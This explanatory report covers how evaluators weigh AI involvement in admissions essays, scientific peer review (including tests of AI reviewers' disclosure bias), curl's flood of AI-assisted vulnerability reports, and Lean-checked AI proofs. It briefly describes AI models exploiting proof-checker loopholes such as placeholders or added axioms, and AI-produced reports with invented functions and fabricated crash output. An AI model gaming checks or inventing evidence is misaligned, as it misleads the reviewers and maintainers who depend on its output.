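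Most suspicions of AI use probably lower an essay's rating only slightly. After the researchers adjusted for measured essay quality, the applicant's background and whether AI had really written the essay, each step towards "very likely AI" in an officer's judgement was associated with a quality rating 0.11 points lower on a six-point scale. An essay judged "moderately likely AI" would be rated about a third of a point lower than one judged "moderately likely human". The drop was much larger for essays that officers called "very likely AI", but they made that judgement only 22 times in 460.

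Whether AI had written the essay made no detectable difference to its rating after accounting for the officer's suspicion. An applicant wrongly suspected of using AI could therefore lose about as much as one who had used it. However, the suspicions were not randomly assigned, and an officer might both mark an essay down and suspect AI because it was bland.

Some groups may also face a higher risk of wrongful suspicion than others. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) describes experiments on whether suspicion varies with a writer's gender, race or nationality, and notes that a group suspected less often could still suffer more when it is suspected. At this programme, an officer who knew how common AI use was among international applicants might suspect all of them, including the 31% with no flagged essays. Mistakes can have serious consequences outside admissions too. Andras Molnar,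 a psychologist at the University of Michigan, points to lawsuits against colleges by students who were failed or expelled over suspected AI use.

### Three grounds for a penalty

An admissions officer might mark down an AI-written essay for any of three reasons, which call for different responses: the applicant broke a rule, the officer learns less about the applicant from the essay, or the officer dislikes AI text.

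Breaking the rules on AI use is a reason to doubt an applicant's honesty, however good the essay is. This reason applies only where such rules exist, and fairness requires better evidence than a hunch that is wrong at least a third of the time. The master's programme prohibited any use of AI to write essays, so this reason can't be separated from the other two in its admissions data.

Lost information is a reason to give the essay less weight, which is not the same as counting it against the applicant. A simple estimate of writing ability is

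estimated ability = average + *w* × (essay score − average)

where *w* is how much the essay reveals about its author. Suppose the average is 6 out of 10, and AI use lowers *w* from 0.6 to 0.2. The estimate for someone with an essay scoring 9 falls from 7.8 to 6.6, but the estimate for someone with an essay scoring 4 rises from 4.8 to 5.6. An officer should also allow for the polish that AI adds, which would lower both estimates somewhat.

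Even this neutral adjustment could reduce admissions at a selective programme, because an applicant with an ordinary record may need an outstanding essay to get in. The 1.5-point penalty therefore doesn't prove that officers were punishing anyone. If this explanation is right, the penalty should be concentrated among applicants with strong essays, which researchers could check.

Dislike of AI text, or of the laziness that people infer from AI use, is likely to lower ratings even where AI is allowed and the essay's content is equally informative. A test by the research organisation foundry10 offers weak evidence of this. According to the admissions company GradPilot, people rated the same paragraph's authenticity at 3.98 when the student had no help, 3.68 with an admissions coach and 3.09 with ChatGPT. A coach can also hide a student's real ability, so lost information doesn't easily explain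 why ChatGPT's help lowered the rating about three times as much as a coach's. However, raters may have assumed that ChatGPT did more of the writing, and they were judging authenticity, not deciding whom to admit.

The hiring studies better separate the reasons for discounting AI-assisted work. Freelancer.com supplied the AI tool itself and did not tell employers which applicants had used it, so rule-breaking can't explain why employers stopped valuing tailored proposals. Dislike of AI text could have contributed, but tailored proposals had also stopped predicting good work, which is direct evidence that they had become less informative.

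Abbas Nejad and colleagues come closest to testing for dislike. In their first experiment, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters to real companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT improved the letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations and helped weaker applicants most. It did not raise the chances of an interview, because it mainly improved generic passages rather than the explanation of why the applicant wanted the job, which recruiters cared about more.

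The team then had 401 other recruiters rate some of these letters. Some recruiters learned which letters had involved AI, while others knew only that some had. On average, knowing made no difference to the ratings, which is evidence against a general dislike of AI text. But recruiters who knew gave higher ratings to strong letters written without AI, and were more likely to want to interview the applicants who wrote them. This fits the explanation that AI use removes information, since a strong letter is better evidence of ability when the applicant had no help. The formula also predicts that recruiters who knew would rate weak AI-assisted letters more generously, but the researchers did not find this.

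Many organisations have only application records like those of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. In 2026, 37% of its applicants with enough text to analyse had at least one answer that a detector flagged as AI-generated. On the most widely answered question, mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants with flagged answers as candidates for a place, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers looked human. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* acknowledges that reviewers may have penalised AI use or the answers may have been worse. Language models also scored the early stages, so reviewers' dislike of AI use can explain at most part of the gap.

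None of the studies of AI-written essays shows whether penalizing AI use helps a university choose better students. Testing that would require data on how applicants perform later. *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a trial designed to collect such data, though for a different question. Evaluators at Lead for Ghana, a charity that recruits teachers, scored written applications with or without advice from GPT-4, and the researchers planned to compare how well the selected candidates did in later in-depth interviews. An admissions office could randomly assign some officers to ignore suspected AI use, then compare the interviews or first-year grades of the students each group of officers chose.

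## AI-use statements in scientific peer review

Peer reviewers judge the research in a paper, so the paper's provenance should matter less to them than an essay's does to an admissions officer. But they usually see only a written account of the experiments and rarely rerun them, so provenance might be evidence about things they can't check themselves. Many conferences and journals now require an AI-use statement, in which authors describe what they used AI for.

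### What authors have to disclose

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a section on AI use. Under its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must report AI help with tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, writing proofs and interpreting results. ICLR only recommends reporting help with drafting, editing, figures or literature searches. Its suggested wording also includes how authors checked the AI's work, for example by having two people test AI-written code.

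Required and recommended disclosures can be hard to tell apart. The required list includes "implement methods" and the recommended list includes "create or edit software code", though implementing a method in machine learning usually means writing code. For the 2026 meeting, ICLR had told authors to disclose any use of a language model but had not required a separate section.

Rules at other venues vary. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. The Association for Computing Machinery allows AI-generated content but requires authors to disclose it fully, and tells them to disclose if in doubt. The Association for Computational Linguistics bases its requirement partly on how new the AI's text or ideas are. The engineering society IEEE wants authors to disclose any use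 but gives little guidance on when or where.

Some machine-learning conferences also regulate AI use by reviewers. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI to write or edit a review to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers choose between a stricter and a looser rule on AI use, but authors can insist on the stricter one.

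Most journals now require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, checked 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that 3,556 required disclosure and only 27 banned AI outright. Most journals ask for the statement in the methods section or acknowledgements, where reviewers can read it, but a few ask for it in the cover letter or submission system, where reviewers may never see it.

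### What studies of human reviewers have tested

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports that, as of November 2026, no known study had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The results of three studies on related questions seem to conflict.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from AI, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if the share exceeded 15%. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who wrote their own reviews gave AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 out of 10 and other papers 5.12.

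To compare papers of similar quality, the team set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and used its rating as a measure of quality. Among papers rated 3 or lower in that review, the other human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about one point lower than the rest. Among papers rated 8 or higher, they rated the two groups almost the same. One explanation is that reviewers forgive AI-sounding prose in a strong paper but see it as a sign of carelessness in a weak one.

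But a single review is a noisy measure of quality. If AI-assisted papers are worse on average, an AI-assisted paper with a rating of 3 probably deserved it, while another paper with a 3 is more likely to have had an unlucky review. Suppose that two reviews of the same paper have a correlation of 0.4. The expected gap between equally rated papers, even if reviewers ignored AI text completely, would then be:

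(1 − 0.4) × (5.12 − 4.15) = 0.58 points

More than half of the apparent penalty for weak papers could therefore come from real differences in quality. By the same reasoning, strong papers should show a similar gap, which the researchers did not find. But only 29 of the 1,316 strong papers were AI-assisted, so the estimate for strong papers is imprecise. The study also did not look at AI-use statements, so it can't show how reviewers respond to them.

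In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written and human-written abstracts of the same research. They had 297 people with a computer science background edit abstracts of 45 published papers, giving them either the original abstract or one written by the language model GPT-4o. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published one and voted on whether to accept it. When the editors did not know the source, reviewers accepted 70.6% of the abstracts that began as AI text and 73.0% of those that began as human text, a difference that chance could easily explain.

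The researchers hid the source from reviewers, so this result concerns AI text and not the AI label. The label may have helped the editors, though. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the edited abstracts when the editors knew that AI had written the originals, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.081). If the increase is real, it matches what Tang and colleagues found with programmers repairing Copilot's code.

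In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants with machine-learning expertise read abstracts written by people, edited by AI, or generated by AI from the full paper. The researchers told about half of the participants which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew | Difference |
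|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |
| AI-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |

Readers who knew the source gave every version higher average scores, both for trust and for four other qualities, such as clarity. When they saw all three versions of an abstract together, they chose the AI-edited one 55% of the time. However, trust in AI-generated abstracts barely rose. These abstracts had the highest trust score among readers who were guessing the source and the lowest among those who knew it. Between the two groups, their trust score fell by about 0.37 points relative to that of human-written abstracts. The researchers did not test whether this reversal could be due to chance, and the sample was small. If it is real, disclosure could still hurt an AI-generated paper at a conference, where papers compete for places.

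Uncertainty about the source may also make reviews worse. The guessing group identified the source correctly in 35 of 98 attempts, about the rate expected by chance. Their comments were often about clues to authorship, such as tone or grammatical mistakes, while informed readers wrote more about evidence and usefulness. A believable AI-use statement might therefore help reviewers concentrate on the research.

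These studies differ mainly in what they compared. Sharma and colleagues compared different papers, and the papers with AI text may have been worse. Hazra and colleagues compared versions of the same abstract, but nobody told the reviewers which was which. Akpinar and colleagues compared people who knew the source with people who suspected AI everywhere. An ICLR reviewer, however, will read an AI-use statement in every paper, so the relevant question is whether one statement leads to a lower rating than another.

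In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 article reporting that the perceived quality of manuscripts fell by 0.32 points on a five-point scale when AI help was revealed. They don't mention who rated the manuscripts or what the raters read.

ICLR's 2027 submissions and reviews are public, so researchers will soon be able to compare ratings across many real statements. But authors choose how they use AI and how they describe it, so this comparison would have the same problem as Sharma and colleagues' comparison. A conference could get a clearer answer by hiding the statement from a random half of each paper's reviewers.

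### How AI reviewers responded to the statements

AI models now help review papers too. AAAI, another large AI conference, gave its senior committee members an AI-generated review of each of the 22,977 papers that went through full review for its 2026 meeting. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, by a team at the University of Antwerp, tested whether AI reviewers rate the same paper differently when only its AI-use statement changes.

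The researchers took 150 real ICLR 2027 submissions and replaced the text of each AI-use section. The new statements reported one of six levels of AI use:

- no AI use
- help with writing
- help with code
- help with the research, such as feedback on the experimental design
- an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, while the authors reviewed each step
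- an AI that did all the work

Three more versions of the agent statement named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, bringing the total to nine statements. Each level was based on real statements in the sample, except "no AI use" and "an AI that did all the work".

Six AI models then filled in a version of ICLR's review form, with an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two. One of them, Jev, gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The other five were language models from Anthropic and Google, which rated the papers in two settings: without writing a review, and after writing one. Two of the language models, Sonnet and Argon, saw only four of the statements because of cost. Every model reviewed each version twice in each setting, for a total of 23,652 reviews.

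Statements that AI helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change any model's ratings. Compared with the no-AI statement, average ratings differed by −0.07 to +0.13 points, and the confidence intervals rule out average penalties larger than about 0.2 points. The table shows the results for heavier AI use.

| AI reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after writing a review | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, after writing a review |
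|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every model gave significantly lower ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work. Only Jev, Sonnet and Argon gave significantly lower ratings for the agent statement. Haiku and Flash also did so when the statement named ChatGPT as the agent.

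In nine of the ten comparisons in the table, the language models' penalty was smaller after they had written a review. Flash's penalty for all-AI work fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. This would be expected if closer attention to a paper's content reduces the label's influence, although most of the other changes were small.

The wording of the statements could account for some of the results, because the team tested only one wording for each level. The all-AI statement was also the only statement of AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the paper, so the models may have reacted partly to that omission. The agent statement was blunter than most real ones, which tend to describe AI as having "assisted" or "helped".

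### How a small penalty can cost a paper its place

Reviewers rated papers on a ten-point scale in steps of two, so an average drop of 0.11 points could mean that about one review in 18 fell by a full step while the rest stayed the same. A full step can be enough to turn a paper's acceptance into a rejection.

The Antwerp team simulated a conference that used a single AI reviewer and accepted the top-rated 27.4% of papers, the same rate as ICLR in 2026. At first, every paper had the no-AI statement, and one of its two reviews decided whether it got in. The team then gave one accepted paper at a time the agent statement and replaced its rating with one from a review of that version, keeping all other ratings the same. The paper lost its place if it now ranked below the best rejected paper.

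AI reviewers are inconsistent, so some accepted papers would be rejected after any second review. Depending on the model and setting, two reviews of the same paper with the same statement gave different ratings in 5% to 38% of cases. To separate this inconsistency from the effect of the statement, the researchers also judged each accepted paper by its other no-AI review. For example, if that second review would reject 20 of 100 accepted papers and a review with the agent statement would reject 33, the statement would account for 13 of the rejections.

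The result for Jev was 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 23. For Argon, the agent statement added 16 points when the model gave only a rating and 8 when it wrote a review first. For Sonnet, it added 18 and 10 points respectively, though the 10-point increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. For the other three models, the statement added at most 4 points, which could be due to chance.

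A finer scale made the problem much worse. Besides taking Jev's single most likely rating, the team calculated an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Jev gave each one, which could take values such as 7.83. The agent statement lowered this average for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points overall, and the share of accepted papers that lost their places rose by 77 percentage points. Many accepted papers were just above the cut-off on this scale, so a small drop moved them below it. Most of those papers kept the same rating on the form's six-level scale.

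The simulation changed one paper at a time. If every author disclosed agent use and every paper lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. Real conferences also use several reviewers and a senior decision-maker, who might notice and correct an odd rating.

Human reviewing is also very noisy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A disclosure penalty falls only on authors who disclose, so it matters even if an extra 13 points seems small beside this random noise, which affects all authors alike. Averaging several reviews reduces the noise but doesn't remove a penalty that the reviewers share.

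### Whether the lower ratings are a mistake

The papers in the Antwerp experiment were identical apart from their AI-use statements, so differences in the research can't explain the models' lower ratings. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* treats the penalty as a bias and argues that doubts about AI use should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data more closely.

That is good advice where a reviewer can follow it. But a paper's provenance can still matter after the reviewer has read it, because the text may not reveal whether an experiment ran as described. ICLR encourages but does not require reviewers to look at supplementary material, which can include the code. If experiments run by AI agents contain more hidden errors than those run by people, a reviewer who reads only the main text has some reason to be less confident in the AI-run results. The experiment did not measure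 how often either kind of research is wrong, so it can't show whether a discount of 0.1 or 0.5 points is too large or too small.

The penalties also differ in ways that a shared estimate of risk wouldn't explain. After writing a review, Argon lowered its ratings by 0.32 points for agent use, while Pro raised them by 0.03. A conference that switched from one to the other would change how much it discounted agent use without learning anything new about how reliable AI agents are.

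Removing the penalty would not make an AI model a good reviewer either. With the no-AI statement, Flash rated 96% of the papers as worth at least a weak accept, while Haiku did so for 7%, so the models had very different thresholds. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR papers without any labels, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whether human reviewers thought them strong or weak. Those ratings would have done little to help a conference choose the better papers.

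### What authors leave out

AI-use statements can guide reviewers only if authors report their AI use, and journal authors rarely do. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed in their methods or acknowledgements that AI had helped with the writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when AI use appeared to be roughly 40 times as common as disclosure. AI use grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without.

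The 40-to-1 ratio is a rough estimate. The detection method estimates how much AI text there is in a large group of papers, but can't reliably tell whether a particular paper contains any. It also can't distinguish light polishing, which some journals don't require authors to report, from wholesale drafting. But other counts of disclosure are low too. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a study in which about 2.5% of medical-education articles disclosed AI use, and a 2024 survey in which 81% of researchers said they used AI in their work.

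With so little disclosure, a missing statement tells a reviewer almost nothing. If 0.43% of papers disclose AI use and 40 times as many involve it, 17.2% of all papers involve AI. Among papers without a statement, the share is:

(17.2 − 0.43) / (100 − 0.43) = 16.8%

Silence therefore lowers the chance that a paper involved AI by less than half a percentage point.

Disclosure is much more common at conferences that ask for it prominently. Mohapatra and Pruthi found statements in 64% of the 19,525 submissions they examined from ICLR 2026, and in 40% of 3,216 accepted papers from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. If AI was involved in 81% of the ICLR submissions, matching the survey figure, then about 47% of those without a statement also involved it. The lack of a statement would then be real evidence that AI wasn't used, but a reviewer would still be wrong to treat such papers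 as free of AI.

Many of these statements did not contain the information that readers want most. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 tasks. The researchers rated generating synthetic data highest, with an average of 4.02 out of 5, and editing for readability near the bottom. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Some of that gap must exist because far more authors need help with their prose than with synthetic data.

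The same AI-use statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It described AI help with language only, with no role in the ideas, methods or analysis. The papers had no authors in common, and an AI detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. It may have been true of some of the papers, but a reviewer can't learn much about one project from text that 94 other papers also used.

ICLR's mandatory section seems to have produced fuller answers. The Antwerp team read the statements in 160 submissions for 2027 and found none in which the authors reported using no AI. One statement described AI only as part of the method under study. Of the other 159, 98 reported using AI for more than help with the text and similar tasks, including 24 in which an AI agent had done some of the research largely on its own. Authors may have become more candid, but AI tools had also improved and authors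 were probably using them for more. When nearly every paper reports some AI use, a statement's value to a reviewer depends on its details, such as whether AI ran the experiments and who checked the results.

Like other workers who hide AI use, authors may leave out details because they fear a penalty. They may also forget. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had written partly with AI often misremembered, a week later, which ideas and sentences were their own. A better-designed form could help more with forgetting than with fear of a penalty.

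The AI reviewers' ratings give authors a reason to be vague about how they used AI. Help with research carried no detectable penalty, but some models marked papers down when an agent had run the experiments. Authors can often describe the same project either way. Someone whose agent ran every experiment could write that AI "helped with the experiments", which would be true but incomplete. A reviewer who relies on that statement might check the code less carefully than the work requires.

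## Bug reports and mathematical proofs produced with AI

Bug reports and mathematical proofs are easier for reviewers to test than the experiments in a scientific paper. A programmer can try to trigger a reported bug, although this may take hours, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language before anyone reads it. AI now produces both faster than people can read them, and reviewers have had to decide how much it should matter that AI helped produce the work.

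### Invented vulnerabilities at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) how the project handles reports of security flaws. Several of the seven maintainers on its security team examine a typical report, which takes them anything from hours to days. They were receiving three or four reports a week and dismissing most of them.

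The project had paid for valid reports since 2019, and AI made it easy to write an invalid one that looked serious. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one that attributed the bug to a function that did not exist and included a debugger session showing a crash that had never happened. A maintainer has to search for the function and try to reproduce the crash before rejecting such a report.

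Stenberg first tried rules based on how a report was produced, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them deterred some people, but not enough.

The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, as it announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). This removed a reason to send junk reports without excluding useful AI-assisted ones. Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026).

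The curl project also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub. The number of reports fell sharply. In a February post on *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg wondered whether the move had contributed to the drop, since people might not yet have found the new address. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

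### Accurate reports, but too many

Reports from March onward were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. More of the others described real bugs that weren't security problems. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who sent junk reports for money. But Stenberg said that curl had changed nothing and that the tools had improved. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. This supports his explanation, since curl's bounty could not have affected the reports those projects received.

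By October, invented reports had practically disappeared, and AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months. People still advised Stenberg to ignore anything involving AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replied that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would leave users exposed.

If curl had refused AI-assisted reports, it would have turned away reports of many real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *A curl audit by Aisle* that engineers at the security company Aisle, using AI tools, found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person. He mentions in his newsletter of November 14, 2026, that Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw.

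The project then joined an Anthropic programme that scans important open-source software, and in early November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

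Of these reports, 91% identified real bugs, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities, and the maintainers rated all five of those as low severity. A maintainer who rejected the whole batch because of its origin would have missed 41 real problems. One who accepted it without checking would have introduced a vulnerability, because the completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the problem it warned about. The 11% is not directly comparable with April's 15–16%, because curl had since become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

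Better reports did not save the maintainers time, because a plausible report takes longer to assess than an obvious fake. About 10 reports were arriving each day in late October, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026. From October 26, the project required people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that anyone could help assess them and fix the flaws. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. The team had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but someone else could then have registered the real ones as vulnerabilities on appeal.

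Even so, the backlog continued. In his December 5, 2026, newsletter, Stenberg wrote that the team had put off handling another 25 findings from Anthropic until after its next release.

### When filtering by origin saves time

Producing a report can cost far less than checking it. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000 in labour.

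The cost of finding one valid report depends heavily on how many are invalid:

hours per valid report = hours to assess a report / share of reports that are valid

Suppose each report takes half an hour to read. Reviewers then spend about 3.3 hours reading for each valid report if 15% are valid, and about 16.7 hours if 3% are.

Filtering bug reports by origin makes sense when maintainers can't read them all and those written by AI are less likely to be valid. In an invented example, maintainers receive 50 reports written by AI, of which 3% are valid, and 50 written by people, of which 15% are valid. They have 25 hours, enough to read 50 reports. If they chose at random, they would find 4.5 valid reports on average, but if they read only the human reports, they would find 7.5. Nobody has read the reports yet, so their origin still helps predict which are valid, and the maintainers are right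 to use it.

With the filter, the maintainers refuse an average of 1.5 valid reports without reading them. If one of those describes a serious flaw, the harm could easily outweigh the hours saved. The filter also stops being useful once every report involves AI, because it would then reject all of them, or if AI-written reports become as reliable as human ones, as seems to have happened at curl within a few months.

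A project could instead require everyone to send a script that triggers the problem. Suppose running a script takes five minutes, and the script works for 90% of valid reports and 5% of invalid ones. Maintainers then spend half an hour on each report whose script worked.

| Share of reports that are valid | Hours per valid report, reading everything | Hours per valid report, running scripts first |
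|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 16.7 | 4.5 |

This rule rejects a tenth of the valid reports, whoever wrote them, but a refused reporter can fix the script and try again. AI also makes the rule easier to meet. Stenberg says that good demonstrations used to be difficult for reporters to produce and now take "just a prompt or two". Unlike an admissions essay, a demonstration keeps most of its value as evidence when it becomes that easy to produce, because the maintainer can run it and see whether it works. She has to run it herself, since an AI tool can invent the output.

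A script that reproduces a bug doesn't show that the bug matters. Stenberg complains of reports that combine options in ways nobody is likely to use. Anthropic's 45 findings came with material for reproducing them, but the maintainers still had to work out which were vulnerabilities. For reports like those, the scripts would save less time than the table suggests.

### How maintainers choose what to review

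Most maintainers don't seem to refuse AI-written code outright. The 239 reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said their willingness to review it depended on whether the change was limited in size, had a reason that fitted the project, came with evidence beyond the automated tests, and had a person behind it who would answer questions and maintain the code later. A correct change can fail these conditions, because a reviewer may need hours to work out why it is correct.

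Written policies are similar. The paper cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

curl limits how much each person can submit. After a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes, many of them with long AI-generated explanations, the project reduced the number each contributor could have open at once to two. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents wrote, and a limit gives them a reason to get each change right before sending another.

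Stricter rules can shut out newcomers, who have no track record to reassure a reviewer. The survey paper cites a study of 294 projects, which accepted one-time contributors' changes at a rate about 18% below what the researchers would otherwise have expected. But AI can help newcomers take part. In 2026, curl accepted code from more people than in any previous year, and Stenberg credits AI with giving many of them the help and confidence to contribute. He now spends more of his time reviewing their work.

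Reviewers at companies face the same pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The company reached the target in the tenth month, but the review load per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more changes than human review.

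For now, automated reviewers are a weak substitute for human ones. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and further checks showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and across all settings the models rejected about 9% of the correct ones. These results may be too harsh, because for 32 of the wrong patches the original bug report may not have asked for the behaviour the stricter tests checked. Still, a project that relied on these reviewers alone would let many defects through. curl also uses AI reviewers, but a person approves every change.

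### What a proof checker establishes

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

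Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author could write that the first number is 2*a*, the second is 2*b*, and

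2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*)

Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems. It would reject a step that replaces *a* − (*b* − *c*) with *a* − *b* − *c*, because the last sign should be a plus. The kernel should therefore catch any sign error in a step of a formal proof, but it could miss one in the statement of the theorem.

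A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Once a proof passes, learning that an AI or a famous mathematician wrote it gives no reason to be less or more confident that the stated theorem is true.

In September 2026, an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026). According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. It was the last theorem left on a well-known list of 100 to formalise, which had served as a benchmark for 20 years.

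Checking a formal proof involves more than running Lean once. An author can leave a gap with a placeholder or add a convenient axiom. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, which exposes both. Lean's kernel can also have bugs, and Xena mentions one that undermined its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk because it is unlikely to have the same bug.

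Knowing that AI wrote a proof can help people decide what to check. An AI model trained to get proofs past a checker may find a loophole that a human author wouldn't look for, so Xena advises running extra tests on AI-generated Lean code. As of November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers. They can be run without following the proof, so mathematicians could run them on all Lean code and no longer need to ask who wrote it.

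None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code prevented errors. A single mistake caused all three withdrawals, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake was more likely than not to occur in a manuscript without code even if the code did nothing to prevent errors.

A better reason to treat the unchecked manuscripts carefully is that when a model can attempt thousands of problems, rare errors can make up a noticeable share of the published results. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The true error rate is unknown, but if the model produced a convincing but false proof for 1% of them, that would be 40 problems, equal to about a ninth of the 372 on which OpenAI reported progress.

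### What people still have to judge

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. Lean therefore accepts a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one sentence, but its proof needs a great deal of advanced mathematics.

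People also have to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper announces. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could still have trusted a result that no computer had checked.

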